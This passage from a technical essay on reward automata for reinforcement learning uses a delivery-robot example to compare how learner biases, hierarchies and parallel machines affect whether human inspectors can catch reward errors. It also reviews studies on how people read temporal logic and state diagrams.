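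The delivery robot shows how much can depend on that choice. In the example with 216 candidates, the data don't determine what happens when the robot steps on a decoration while holding an item. The table shows which candidates remain under each rule.

| Rule for choosing | Candidates left | Effect of d on a robot holding an item |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest machine states | 216 | Undetermined |
| Best prediction of the next propositions | 216 | Undetermined |
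| Non-stuttering | 48 | Undetermined |
| Most parallel arrows | 8 | Never leads to `failed` |
| Most self-loops | 1 | None |
| Most arrows into a sink state | 1 | Leads to `failed`, as intended |

The preference for self-loops selects the automaton that ignores decorations once the robot is holding something, because transitions that no trace uses become self-loops. Drawings omit self-loops, so readers can't see that the data never covered those transitions. DISC has a similar penalty on transitions between different states and would make the same choice here. Shvo and colleagues found that this penalty, together with absorbing states, was crucial for good predictions on new traces.

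The preference for parallel arrows is worse. In four of its eight candidates, stepping on a decoration while carrying both items leads to `done`, because o already leads there and a second arrow to the same state adds no further penalty. The robot would then receive its full reward for breaking a decoration.

With a preference for a sink, the learner selects the intended automaton. If no run had ever touched a decoration, a learner allowed six states would still select nearly the same automaton, except that breaking a decoration after the delivery would cancel the reward. But this works only if the unseen event is bad. If the missing event were "passes a window", the same rule would forbid the robot to pass windows.

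The penalty for self-loops therefore treats events that nobody compared as harmless, while the penalty for arrows outside the sink treats them as forbidden. For a robot near fragile objects, treating them as forbidden is usually safer, because a needless ban tends to show up in training, when the robot takes detours or gives up, while a missing ban may go unnoticed until something breaks. An inspector should find out which assumption the learner makes, because it isn't visible in the finished automaton.

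Non-stuttering is more a fact about the task than a preference, so a learner should impose it only if someone knows it to be true. It makes an automaton easier to follow because readers needn't work out what happens when the same event occurs twice in a row. It also saves a lot of computation. In Shehab and colleagues' patrol task, it removed about 96 per cent of the negative examples and cut the solver's time from about 7 seconds to 0.8. Their 2026 learner has an optional constraint for such prior knowledge.

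Written instructions can have side effects similar to those of penalties. The critic's prompt in *ARM-FM* requires all irrelevant or zero-reward events to be merged into one "else" arrow that leads back to the same state. The delivery robot earns 0 for stepping on a decoration, so following this instruction literally would delete the ban on doing so. It would also delete the pickups, which earn 0 as well. The instruction is safe only if every event that matters has its own reward or penalty. Later parts of the prompt encourage this by asking for rewards for progress and a search for failures that the machine penalizes too lightly.

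### Adding the rule directly

Someone who already knows that decorations are off limits can add that rule to the finished automaton, using a method described by Shvo and colleagues, instead of relying on a penalty to recover it. An engineer writes the rule as a separate two-state automaton, with states for "no decoration so far" and "decoration broken". Software runs it alongside the learned automaton and accepts a trace only if both do. After minimization, the result for the two-item robot has six machine states and an explicit failure state, whichever of the 216 or 3,125 candidates the learner returned.

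The rule "never step on a decoration" is slightly too strict for this robot. The original automaton gives the run c m o d a value of 1 because the accident comes after the delivery, but the combined automaton gives it 0. Shvo and colleagues warn that an added rule can reject traces that people had labelled as good, and they recommend checking the result against the data, which would catch this problem only if the data contained a run such as c m o d.

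A template has a similar effect, but it is applied before learning. The engineer fixes part of the automaton, such as an arrow for d from every unfinished state to `failed`, and the learner fills in the rest. This settles all three free entries for the two-item robot without any comparisons, and with ten items it avoids 1,023 comparisons. It also gives the inspector less to read, because software can draw the ban once, as a note that applies to every state. However, learning can no longer reveal a mistake in the engineer's rule unless the learner reports comparisons that contradict the template.

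### Whether anyone has asked the readers

Lutz and colleagues measured how accurately their automata found anomalies and how long learning took, but they didn't test which penalties helped people. They write that Shvo and colleagues "have demonstrated that DFAs are inherently interpretable models" (DFAs are automata that accept or reject a trace). But in their 2020 paper, Shvo and colleagues leave detailed study of interpretability to separate work and recommend usability studies with the intended users.

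*Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) had already asked which properties make automata interpretable. It proposed four: people can draw automata, follow their computation, use them to generate examples, and have a good theory of how they work. Small size is not one of the four, and the automaton that ignores decorations has all four properties just as much as the intended one does.

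## Dividing a large automaton into smaller ones

With ten items, the delivery robot's automaton has 1,026 machine states, and no rule for choosing among candidate automata can make it smaller. Engineers can make it more manageable by splitting it into parts, as programmers do with long programs. The parts can take turns, with one machine calling another, or they can all run at once. Either arrangement can make the description far shorter, but a reader then has to work out what the parts do together.

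### How one machine calls another

In 2023 Furelos-Blanco and colleagues introduced hierarchies of reward machines, in which one machine can call another as a program calls a subroutine. The calling machine moves on only when the called machine reaches its accepting state.

Their Book task takes place in a crafting world. The agent makes paper by collecting a material (p) and taking it to a workshop (w). It makes leather from another material (l) at the same workshop, and then finishes the book at a second workshop (v). Paper and Leather are machines with three states each. The root, the machine at the top of the hierarchy, has five states:

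| Root state | Call or event | Context | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing made | call Paper | not l | paper made |
| nothing made | call Leather | none | leather made |
| paper made | call Leather | none | both made |
| leather made | call Paper | none | both made |
| both made | event v | none | finished |

The context is a condition that must hold when the call starts. The only one here ensures that only Leather starts when p and l are true in the same step. Without it, both calls could start, and the machine would have two possible next states.

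A call also has to wait until the called machine can take its first step, since otherwise Paper would start before the agent had collected anything. The exit condition of a machine state combines these requirements for every way out of it. For "nothing made" it is

$$(\lnot l \land p) \lor l.$$

A call stack tracks unfinished calls. On the trace p w l w v, the event p starts Paper and adds a stack entry recording that the root should resume at "paper made". Paper reaches its accepting state on w, so the entry comes off the stack and the root resumes. The events l and w do the same for Leather, and v finishes the task.

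Only the running machine reads events. If the agent collects p and then l before going to the workshop, the Paper machine ignores l, and the agent has to collect l again after making the paper. A reader could easily miss this, because "paper and leather in any order" sounds as if the agent could gather both materials first.

### When calls make the description shorter

A machine may not call itself, even indirectly, so software can expand any hierarchy into a flat automaton by replacing each call with a copy of the called machine. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues proved that the flat version can be exponentially larger. In their example, the lowest machine reads a and then b, which takes two edges. Each machine above it calls the one below twice in a row, which also takes two edges. A hierarchy of height $h$ therefore has $2h$ edges, but in the flat version the number doubles at every level:

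$$E_1 = 2, \qquad E_h = 2E_{h-1} = 2^h.$$

For $h = 10$, the smaller automata have 20 edges and 30 states in total, while the flat automaton has 1,024 edges and 1,025 states. Merging states cannot shrink the flat automaton, because it has to record how far the agent has got through 512 repetitions of the sequence a b.

Dividing an automaton saves states only when the smaller machines are reused. If each machine called the one below it only once and did nothing else, ten machines with 20 states in total could be replaced by a single edge.

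Even the Book hierarchy is slightly larger than its flat version. It has 11 states and nine edges across three machines, while the smallest flat automaton has eight of each. The separate Paper machine starts to save reading when other tasks also call it, as Map does in the same experiments. Someone who has already checked Paper and Leather only has to read the five states of Book's root machine.

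### Learning a hierarchy

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' algorithm, LHRM, learns automata for simple tasks first. For a harder task, it then looks for a root automaton with as few states as possible that can call the ones it has already learned. Finding the root for the MilkBucket task took 1.5 seconds on average. The same algorithm took 3.2 seconds to learn a flat automaton for the task, and three other flat learners took between 17.1 and 347.5 seconds. The fairest comparison with the 3.2 seconds is 2.4 seconds, which includes the 0.9 seconds LHRM had already spent on the bucket.

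The advantage is much clearer on longer tasks. BookQuill adds a quill to the book, and Cake combines batter, milk and sugar. LHRM learned the hierarchies for Book, BookQuill and Cake in minutes, but learning an informative flat automaton for any of them was infeasible within the two-hour limit.

The table gives the average time LHRM spent on each root in an open grid, both when it could call every lower-level machine and when it could call only those the task required.

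| Task | Levels | All lower machines callable | Only the necessary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MilkBucket | 2 | 1.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Book | 2 | 191.2 s | 45.8 s |
| BookQuill | 3 | 17.9 s | 4.5 s |
| Cake | 4 | 74.5 s | 9.1 s |

Each additional machine gives the learner more ways to label an edge, so learning slows as the collection grows. Shortening the list of callable machines speeds it up, but someone has to know which ones the task needs.

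The researchers also gave LHRM the propositions and their detectors, a fixed set of 13 tasks, and each task's level in the hierarchy. A curriculum held back the harder tasks until the agent did well on the easier ones. The environment marked every run as a success, a failure or unfinished. The algorithm didn't discover that making paper was a useful subtask, because the researchers had already made it a task of its own. They list proposing tasks and forming propositions from raw data as future work.

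The learned roots also sometimes had more edges than they needed. The root for Book averaged 5.8, although five are enough. LHRM minimizes the number of machine states, but its solver settings allow superfluous edges, which an inspector may then have to interpret. The researchers say that these edges are rare and that further examples eventually remove them.

### Why calls do not help with unordered subtasks

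Calls hide the steps inside a subtask, but the root still has to record which subtasks are complete. If $k$ subtasks can be completed in any order, there are $2^k$ combinations to record, just as in a flat automaton. *FORM* similarly criticizes hierarchies for being unable to break up a condition about all objects of a kind.

For the delivery robot, each item is a single event, so it has no steps to move into a smaller automaton. Suppose instead that each of the ten items takes three events (fetching a key, opening a locker and taking out the item) and that the robot finishes one errand before starting the next. The flat automaton then needs 11,266 machine states, while a hierarchy needs 1,076, with five for each errand (including a failure state) and 1,026 for the root. This is less than a tenth of the flat total, but the root is still as large as the original automaton, which was already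 too big to read.

An engineer might try splitting the items into two groups of five. Each group would have its own 33-state machine, and a six-state root could call the two machines in either order, for a total of 72 states. This hierarchy would be easy to read, but it would define a different task. Only one called machine runs at a time, so the robot would have to complete one group before starting the other, and any item it picked up too early from the second group wouldn't count.

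### Running the parts side by side

The $2^k$ combinations disappear from the drawing if all the parts run at the same time and read every event. Give each item a tracker with two machine states, `missing` and `held`. Then add a supervisor with three states: `working`, `done` and `failed`. The supervisor goes from `working` to `failed` on d, and from `working` to `done` on o if every tracker is in `held`. The total is

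$$2k + 3 \text{ machine states.}$$

| | Two items | Ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Machine states, flat | 6 | 1,026 |
| Machine states, in parallel | 7 | 23 |
| Edges, flat | 9 | 6,145 |
| Edges, in parallel | 4 | 12 |
| Pairs of state and event, flat | 24 | 12,312 |
| Pairs of state and event, in parallel | 28 | 276 |

With two items, the parallel version has one more state than the flat automaton, so there is little reason to divide it. With ten items, an inspector who spends five seconds on each pair of state and event can check the parallel version in 23 minutes, while the flat automaton would take 17 hours. The errands with keys and lockers need 43 machine states in parallel form, and the robot can switch between errands freely. A flat automaton that allowed the same switching would have more than a million states.

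The parallel form can also reduce the number of comparisons a learner needs. In the earlier example, 216 automata fitted the comparisons when the robot had stepped on decorations only with empty hands. In the parallel version, the supervisor has a single arrow for d, which applies whatever the robot is holding. Only the intended automaton among the 216 has this form, so a learner restricted to this form needs no further comparisons, as with a template.

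The restriction depends on the ban being independent of the robot's load. If it isn't, no automaton of this form is correct. For example, if decorations mattered only while the robot was carrying hot coffee, the engineer would have to make the arrow for d conditional on the coffee tracker. A learner that couldn't add such conditions would fail to fit the data.

### What the reader has to put back together

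The combined automaton can be wrong even when every part is correct. Suppose the robot already has the mail, and c and o become true in the same step. If the supervisor checks the trackers before they update, the coffee is still recorded as missing and the visit doesn't count. If it checks them afterwards, the delivery is complete. The drawings are identical in both cases, so an inspector also needs to know the order in which the software updates the parts. A flat automaton, by contrast, has an explicit next state for that combination of events.

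Contexts in a hierarchy are similarly confusing. A context applies only to the step that starts the call, not to later steps where the called machine has returned to its own initial state. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show that if the called machine is simply copied into its caller, the copy wrongly keeps checking the context. Their conversion algorithm has to add a second initial state to prevent this. A reader who expands the calls mentally could make the same mistake.

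Safety rules can be hard to find in a hierarchy. When the researchers added lava to the grid, the learned Paper machine grew from two edges to four, because stepping on lava at either stage now led to failure. The root for BookQuill kept its four states and four edges, with no failure state of its own. The ban took effect through the machines it called, since a failure in any of them fails the whole task. To tell whether the ban is complete, an inspector therefore has to check every machine below the root, because a single one without the lava rule would let the agent cross lava during that subtask.

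Reuse makes such an omission more serious. Book and Map both call Paper, and BookQuill calls Book, so a mistake in Paper affects three other tasks. In the height-ten example, a mistake in the lowest machine would recur 512 times in one run. But an inspector has to find and correct the mistake only once, whereas a flat automaton could contain hundreds of copies of the machine, some wrong and others right.

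An inspector's approval of a machine is also valid only while the machines it calls stay the same. LHRM replaces a machine whenever a new run contradicts it. If it replaces Paper after someone has approved Book, the reward for Book can change even though the diagram of Book's root does not. An inspector would need a record of which tasks call each machine, and would have to review all of those tasks when the machine changes.

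The labelling function can be shared too. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train one set of detectors on labelled trajectories and use it for every reward machine in the same environment. In a simulated robotics task, their agent learned to pick up three boxes in turn, although no training trajectory involved more than one box. Agents trained with a neural network that predicted rewards directly had an average return of zero or less on all seven tasks. Sharing detectors makes better use of limited data, but an error in the detector for "red" affects every machine that uses it. Li and colleagues also warn that propositions can remain ambiguous even when the formal language is precise.

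All this extra work might cancel out the benefit of smaller drawings, which is why experiments with nested diagrams matter.

### Richer machines

Another way to shorten an automaton is to make its transitions more expressive. Some extensions give the machine extra memory, and others allow more general conditions. Each extension removes information from the drawing that the reader then has to keep track of.

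**First-order reward machines.** Conditions such as "all items", from *FORM*, have already reduced the delivery robot's automaton to four states. They also allow a machine to be reused in environments of different sizes. *FORM* learned one in a grid with two yellow checkpoints and reused it in grids with four and six. On a task that combined "any blue checkpoint" with "all yellow checkpoints", its learner found the right machine, while a learner limited to ordinary propositions ran out of time.

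The reader has to know that "any" applies only to the latest observation, while "all" applies to a buffer of past observations, which the machine empties whenever it changes state. Suppose the robot must sign in at reception before collecting all the items. If it picks up the coffee on its way to reception, the coffee doesn't count, although most readers would expect it to. The learner also builds its list of objects from the recorded traces, so "all items" could leave out an item that no run had reached.

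**Pushdown reward machines.** Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack on which the machine can store symbols. In their maze task, an agent has to find a treasure and return by the same route. The machine stores the moves on the way out and checks them off in reverse on the way back, which takes four machine states for a route of any length. An ordinary reward machine would need a separate state for every route it had to remember. With four directions and up to ten moves, there are

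$$\frac{4^{11}-1}{3} = 1{,}398{,}101$$

possible routes, although walls would rule many of them out.

Machines in a hierarchy can't call themselves, so their call stack has a maximum depth and a flat equivalent always exists. A pushdown machine's stack can grow without limit, so the machine may have no flat equivalent. Each of its arrows carries an event, the symbol that must be on top of the stack, the symbols that replace it and a reward, though some arrows fire without an event. To follow a run, a reader has to write down the stack at every step, but in the maze only the top symbol matters for choosing the next move.

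**Counting reward automata**, which Bester and colleagues introduced in 2024, suit tasks that involve quantities. Collecting three each of ten different items takes about a million machine states in a flat automaton, but only a few if the machine has ten counters. Varricchione and colleagues warn that training can slow down as the counters grow, because the agent still has to learn how to act for different counter values. They also note that two counters are enough to express anything a computer can compute. No program can therefore decide for every such machine whether it ever gives a reward. Comparing two of them by running them in step, which finds any difference between ordinary automata, might never finish for the same reason.

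**Symbolic reward machines.** Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replace propositions with formulas about the environment state itself. If a decoration occupies one square of the office, the arrow to `failed` might carry the condition

$$4 \le x < 5 \;\land\; 6 \le y < 7$$

instead of the letter d. This removes the need for a separate labelling function and lets an inspector see exactly what counts as stepping on the decoration. If the formula ended at $x < 4.5$, half the square would be unprotected, and the mistake would be visible on the arrow.

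The number of machine states doesn't fall, so the ten-item robot still needs 1,026. The labels get longer, and the reader needs a floor plan to understand them. With 20 decorations, the condition would have to list 20 areas. If a robot sees through a camera, the environment state might consist of pixel values, and a formula about individual pixels would mean little to a reader.

### Why comparisons do not reveal the parts

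In the work described here, none of these machines was learned from trajectory comparisons. The learners for hierarchies and first-order machines use the agent's own runs and their outcomes. Krug and Neider's learner starts with a one-state machine and revises it whenever the predicted reward differs from the environment's reward. The user supplies either the possible conditions or templates whose values the learner fills in. The pushdown and counting machines were already available when training began.

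A hierarchy and its flat equivalent give every trace the same value, so a person cannot tell the two automata apart by comparing traces. Even unlimited comparisons could therefore determine the reward without showing how to divide the automaton. The division has to come from another source, such as a preference for short descriptions or an engineer's knowledge of the task.

People could compare attempts at each subtask separately. For Book, they could compare attempts at making paper, then attempts at making leather, and finally complete runs, much as LHRM moves from easier tasks to harder ones. An algorithm such as REMAP would then learn several small automata instead of one large one. Someone would still have to choose the subtasks, and the root would still track every combination of them if they could come in any order.

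## Testing whether people read the automaton correctly

People can misread an automaton even when it fits on one page. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people check a reward machine for errors, so the best evidence comes from related experiments on temporal logic and on state diagrams from software engineering. In the main temporal logic experiment, people approved many specifications that allowed failure. In the state diagram experiments, even people with little training could usually follow the diagram from one state to the next. Inspecting a reward machine is harder than following a single run, because the inspector has to decide whether any possible run would get the wrong reward.

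### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues, who found the 25 untested claims of interpretability mentioned earlier, also ran an experiment with 62 adults. Participants looked at a grid on which a blue team had to reach a flag and carry it home, in some cases while avoiding red players who stood still. Next to the grid was a specification in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as position. It limited where the blue players could be at what times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win the game, and they could choose from three answers:

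- The specification is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that obeys it loses.

Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. The specifications were 17 to 49 symbols long and came in three formats: a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants practised on each format beforehand. They earned 67 cents for every correct answer, and the best scorer got an extra $25.

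On average, participants answered 45 per cent of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

People who rejected an unsafe specification for the wrong reason got no credit, so the 45 per cent understates how often they would have stopped a bad specification. More worryingly, participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed a loss, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it.

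The same habit would be dangerous with the delivery robot. The automaton that ignores decorations once the robot has both items gives the right values for c m o and c d m o, so a reader looking for confirmation has little reason to try c m d o.

People who were more familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.28. The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An expert's confidence in an automaton may therefore be weak evidence that the automaton is correct.

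Neither the format nor the length of the specification significantly affected accuracy. Participants said they preferred the English text but did no better with it, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. The evidence that length doesn't matter is weaker, because mistakes became slightly more common as specifications got longer and the range of lengths was narrow. It doesn't establish that people would read 34 machine states as accurately as six.

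Researchers still call temporal logic readable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes it as a "compact and interpretable language", but sensibly doesn't require users to read it. Instead, users label example runs as acceptable or not, and answer questions in plain language when they can. In one example, a user accepts a run with a pickup followed by a delivery and rejects one where both happen in the same step.

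### Whether practice improves accuracy

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game, in which one blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols, with the logical operators written as words. This time the only possible answers were valid and invalid.

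A control group answered without having to draw anything. Two other groups first had to draw runs that obeyed the specification, either three winning runs before answering "valid" or one losing run before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any run that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
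| Drew runs, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant (p = 0.453). After Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up, the groups had only 13 to 15 members, so the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least about 16 percentage points. Drawing runs could therefore still help moderately, though in this experiment it added at most five points and took twice as long.

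Overall accuracy averaged 65 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in the earlier experiment, but most of the gap could come from having two possible answers instead of three. Hurley and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the affirmation bias may depend on the task.

The drawings show how people can understand a specification and still misjudge it. When a specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it. They could draw legal winning runs, but seem to have taken them as evidence that every legal run would win. One participant avoided this by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. An inspector could likewise imagine the delivery robot trying to break decorations and still collect its reward.

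Practice in finding mistakes may work better than practice in producing examples. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026) reports an experiment with 155 undergraduates learning to solve logic problems. Students who fixed bugs in worked examples, or filled in missing rules, did significantly better on a later test than students who received passive examples. The test measured problem solving, so it doesn't show whether the same exercises would make people better at inspecting automata.

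### What people find easy and hard in formal logic

One reason for the low scores is that judging a whole specification is much harder than following one run. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) compared several tasks in linear temporal logic. They started the project after a roboticist introducing the logic in a talk made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

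In one round, 29 researchers who had used the logic before were wrong 15 per cent of the time when they explained a formula in English, and 28 per cent of the time when they wrote one from an English sentence. For 57 students, the error rates were 23 and 47 per cent. Both groups made fewer mistakes when they only had to say whether a trace satisfied a formula.

The runs in that study never ended, but a delivery does. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues ran similar tests on the finite-trace version of the logic, which is closer to a reward automaton. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

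| Group | Matching a trace | Explaining a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |

The researchers didn't necessarily understand the logic less well than the students. They answered a random selection of the questions, many of them in a 15-minute slot, while the students had just had lectures on the subject and worked at home. But the order of difficulty is the same in every row, which suggests that people can check a trace with a known value more reliably than say what a whole specification means.

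Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found that, even on single traces, participants did better when the trace satisfied the formula than when it violated it. In one group, right answers about violations didn't significantly outnumber wrong ones.

Siu and colleagues also review older experiments on Z, a notation for specifying software. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested students taking a course in formal specification. The students were right 89 per cent of the time about symbols, 79 per cent about logical implications and 63 per cent about incomplete operations. Again, accuracy fell as the questions required more reasoning.

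Vinter and colleagues found that people trained in the specification language Z often relied on habits from everyday language instead of logic, particularly when a specification mentioned real things. The same could happen with reward automata, whose advocates count meaningful names such as "coffee picked up" as a strength. A reader who knows that robots shouldn't break decorations may assume that the automaton forbids it and check less carefully.

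Readers of temporal logic also add rules that aren't there. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online tutor whose 254 users answered 2,261 questions, 23 per cent of them wrongly. The most common misconception was to assume that a condition always applied when the formula didn't say so, which accounted for 29 per cent of the wrong answers. The equivalent mistake with an automaton would be to see an arrow for d from `none` to `failed` and assume that every other machine state has one.

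### What experiments on state diagrams add

People may read an automaton more accurately than a formula, because an automaton has no operators like "until" and no "always" that can be left out. Software engineers have run similar tests on statecharts, which show states connected by arrows and are part of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for designing software.

*Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states* (Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues, 2009) describes five experiments with 284 people in total. The diagrams had 10 to 25 states. In the first two experiments, students answered questions about moving from state to state in diagrams of a cash machine and a phone call. Average scores were between 90 and 97 per cent, although most students in the second experiment had only a few months' experience.

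Accuracy fell with harder material. In the last experiment, 24 professionals studied a digital watch and answered between 64 and 75 per cent of direct questions correctly, even with the diagram in front of them. These questions also asked how the system behaved, and nobody had to find a mistake in the design.

The experiments mainly tested composite states, which are states that contain a smaller diagram. These resemble the calls in a hierarchy of reward machines, though the rules for entering and leaving them differ. Each experiment compared a nested diagram with a flat one that described the same system. Across all five experiments, people scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on direct questions with the nested version. An earlier experiment by the same group, with 38 students, compared zero, one and two levels of nesting, and the flat diagram was easiest.

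The professionals, by contrast, scored higher with nesting (75 per cent) than without it (64 per cent). Cruz-Lemus and colleagues think experience made the difference, and their analysis of this experiment alone found the effect highly significant. Their combined analysis gave the same result a p-value of 0.088, which is more plausible because each group had only 12 people and scores varied widely. When the professionals later had to recall the diagram, those who had seen the nested version scored lower (78 per cent against 89 per cent).

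Dividing an automaton of 10 to 25 states into a hierarchy doesn't reliably help readers and may confuse inexperienced ones. The experiments provide much less evidence about automata as large as the ten-item robot's, for which even a confusing hierarchy could be better than none.

Size seems to affect how well people understand diagrams. In *The Impact of Structural Complexity on the Understandability of UML Statechart Diagrams*, Cruz-Lemus, Maes and colleagues found a significant effect when they measured size by features such as the numbers of states, events and transitions. The actions attached to states also made a difference. The number of states alone would therefore be a crude predictor of whether people can read a reward automaton.

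These results suggest that most people could follow one trace through a small reward automaton with few mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that people would notice a fault they weren't looking for. One practical advantage of an automaton over a formula is that an inspector can check its table entry by entry. For the two-item robot, this means making 24 small decisions, such as where d should lead from `both`, without having to imagine all possible runs.

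But each decision depends on knowing what the machine state means. The names `coffee` and `both` make this easy, but a learner usually returns numbered states, so the reader first has to work out that state 3 means "has both items". A mistake there could affect every judgement about that state.

### Studies of learned reward functions

Studies of reward learning often involve people, usually as a source of data. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants spent about an hour rating trajectories and completing surveys, including one on how demanding they found the work. The researchers then learned a reward function from each person's ratings and trained agents on it, without requiring participants to read it.

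*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) comes closer. Each participant saw five reward functions and gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each. They could study the reward function for as long as they liked and saw their current score during demonstrations. They had to understand the reward well enough to act on it, but they took it as given, while an inspector has to ask whether it is the right reward.

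### A test an inspector could run

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because software can create faulty automata and knows exactly what is wrong with each one. A test with the delivery robot could work as follows:

1. Describe the task in plain English, and build correct automata for two items (6 machine states) and four items (18 machine states).
2. Make copies with one planted error each, and mix them with an equal number of correct copies that look different because their states are numbered and arranged differently.
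3. Show the automata one at a time, and ask whether each is correct and how confident the participant is.
4. If a participant rejects an automaton, ask for a trace that it scores wrongly.
5. Record the time for each answer, and don't reveal the results until the end.

The trace in step 4 helps distinguish people who found the error from those who rejected the automaton by luck. Software can run the trace through both the correct and the faulty automaton and count the error as found only if their outputs differ. The capture-the-flag experiments didn't have such a direct measure for every participant, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

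The planted errors should resemble mistakes that occur in practice, such as a missing arrow for d. When Prasad and colleagues wrote wrong answers for their tutor, random changes to a formula often produced answers that nobody would choose, so they based the changes on known misconceptions. For reward automata, the best source would be mistakes from real learners. Results should be reported separately for each kind of error because some are much easier to see than others.

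The test needs correct automata as well as faulty ones. Otherwise, someone could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Let $p$ be the share of automata that are faulty before inspection, $D$ the share of faulty ones that the inspector rejects and $F$ the share of correct ones that the inspector rejects by mistake. The share of approved automata that are still faulty is

$$\frac{p(1-D)}{p(1-D)+(1-p)(1-F)}.$$

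If one automaton in ten is faulty, different inspectors would give these results:

| Faulty automata rejected | Correct automata rejected | Faulty share of approved automata |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 20% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 20% | 0.7% |

The inspector in the third row, who catches 60 per cent of the faults, only halves the risk. Three quarters of this inspector's rejections would be false alarms, each of which someone would have to investigate. Overall accuracy is misleading here because, with one faulty automaton in ten, this inspector is right 78 per cent of the time, while someone who approves everything is right 90 per cent of the time.

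Once the basic test works, researchers could change one feature at a time, such as whether self-loops are drawn. They could also replace "decoration" with a neutral word to see whether common sense interferes with reading the automaton. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, which might reduce the affirmation bias. With automata, this would mean showing the learned automaton next to another that fits the same comparisons.

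### How many people the test would need

Suppose the researchers want to know whether people find fewer errors in the four-item automaton than in the two-item one. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If a separate group reads each size, the number of people per group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\Delta^2},$$

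where $s$ is the standard deviation of people's scores and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. With the 20 points that Siu and colleagues observed, this gives 63 people per group.

That number is too low, because their participants judged 30 cases each. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points over 30 cases, so genuine differences between people account for about 18 of the 20 points. Suppose each person in the new test sees only five faulty automata and finds about 60 per cent of the errors. Chance then contributes

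$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{5}} \approx 0.22,$$

or 22 points. Combined with the 18 points of real differences, this makes a standard deviation of about 28, and the test needs about 125 people per group, or 250 in total.

The study would need far fewer participants if everyone read automata of both sizes, with half starting on the larger one. Skilled readers would score higher on both, so differences between people would largely cancel out when the two scores are compared. About 75 participants would be enough, or somewhat more if size affects some people much more than others.

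Each participant would inspect five faulty and five correct automata of each size. At five seconds per table entry, a careful check takes two minutes for a two-item automaton and nine minutes for a four-item one, so the session would last almost two hours. Each five-item automaton would take 20 minutes, and participants might then miss errors because they are tired rather than because the automaton is large.

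These numbers are for comparing averages. Measuring how good one particular inspector is takes many more automata per person. Estimating a detection rate of around 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 faulty automata. Showing that an inspector is very good takes fewer, because someone who misses 10 per cent of faults would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding all the errors in 29 faulty automata.

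## Finding which errors a reader can see and which lie outside the automaton

Most people would overlook some errors in an automaton, but even an inspector who caught them all would approve some bad rewards. A reward function also includes the detectors that supply the propositions, and a drawing of the automaton doesn't show how they work. Planting errors in the delivery robot's reward one at a time helps show which ones people can catch by reading the automaton.

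### Six planted errors

The table assumes that the inspector reads every arrow correctly and knows the robot's instructions. The examples use two items, except for the missing-arrow example, in which the ten-item automaton lacks one of the 1,024 arrows that should lead to `failed`.

| Planted error | What changes in the automaton | Does a perfect reader catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The mail counts only if the robot already has the coffee | One arrow | Yes |
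| The automaton ignores decorations for one combination of items | One arrow is missing | Yes, but only by knowing that it should be there |
| The coffee detector fires on any cup | Nothing | No |
| The robot wedges a fire door open, and no proposition covers this | Nothing | No, though the list of propositions may be a reminder |
| The penalty for breaking a decoration is too small to deter a shortcut | A number | Only with a floor plan and the training settings |
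| People mistook unfinished deliveries for finished ones | Several arrows, or nothing | Only if the propositions record what was unfinished |

If the mail counts only after the coffee, no arrow leads to the state `mail`, and only one path leads to `both`. Anyone who knows that the two can come in either order will see the mistake.

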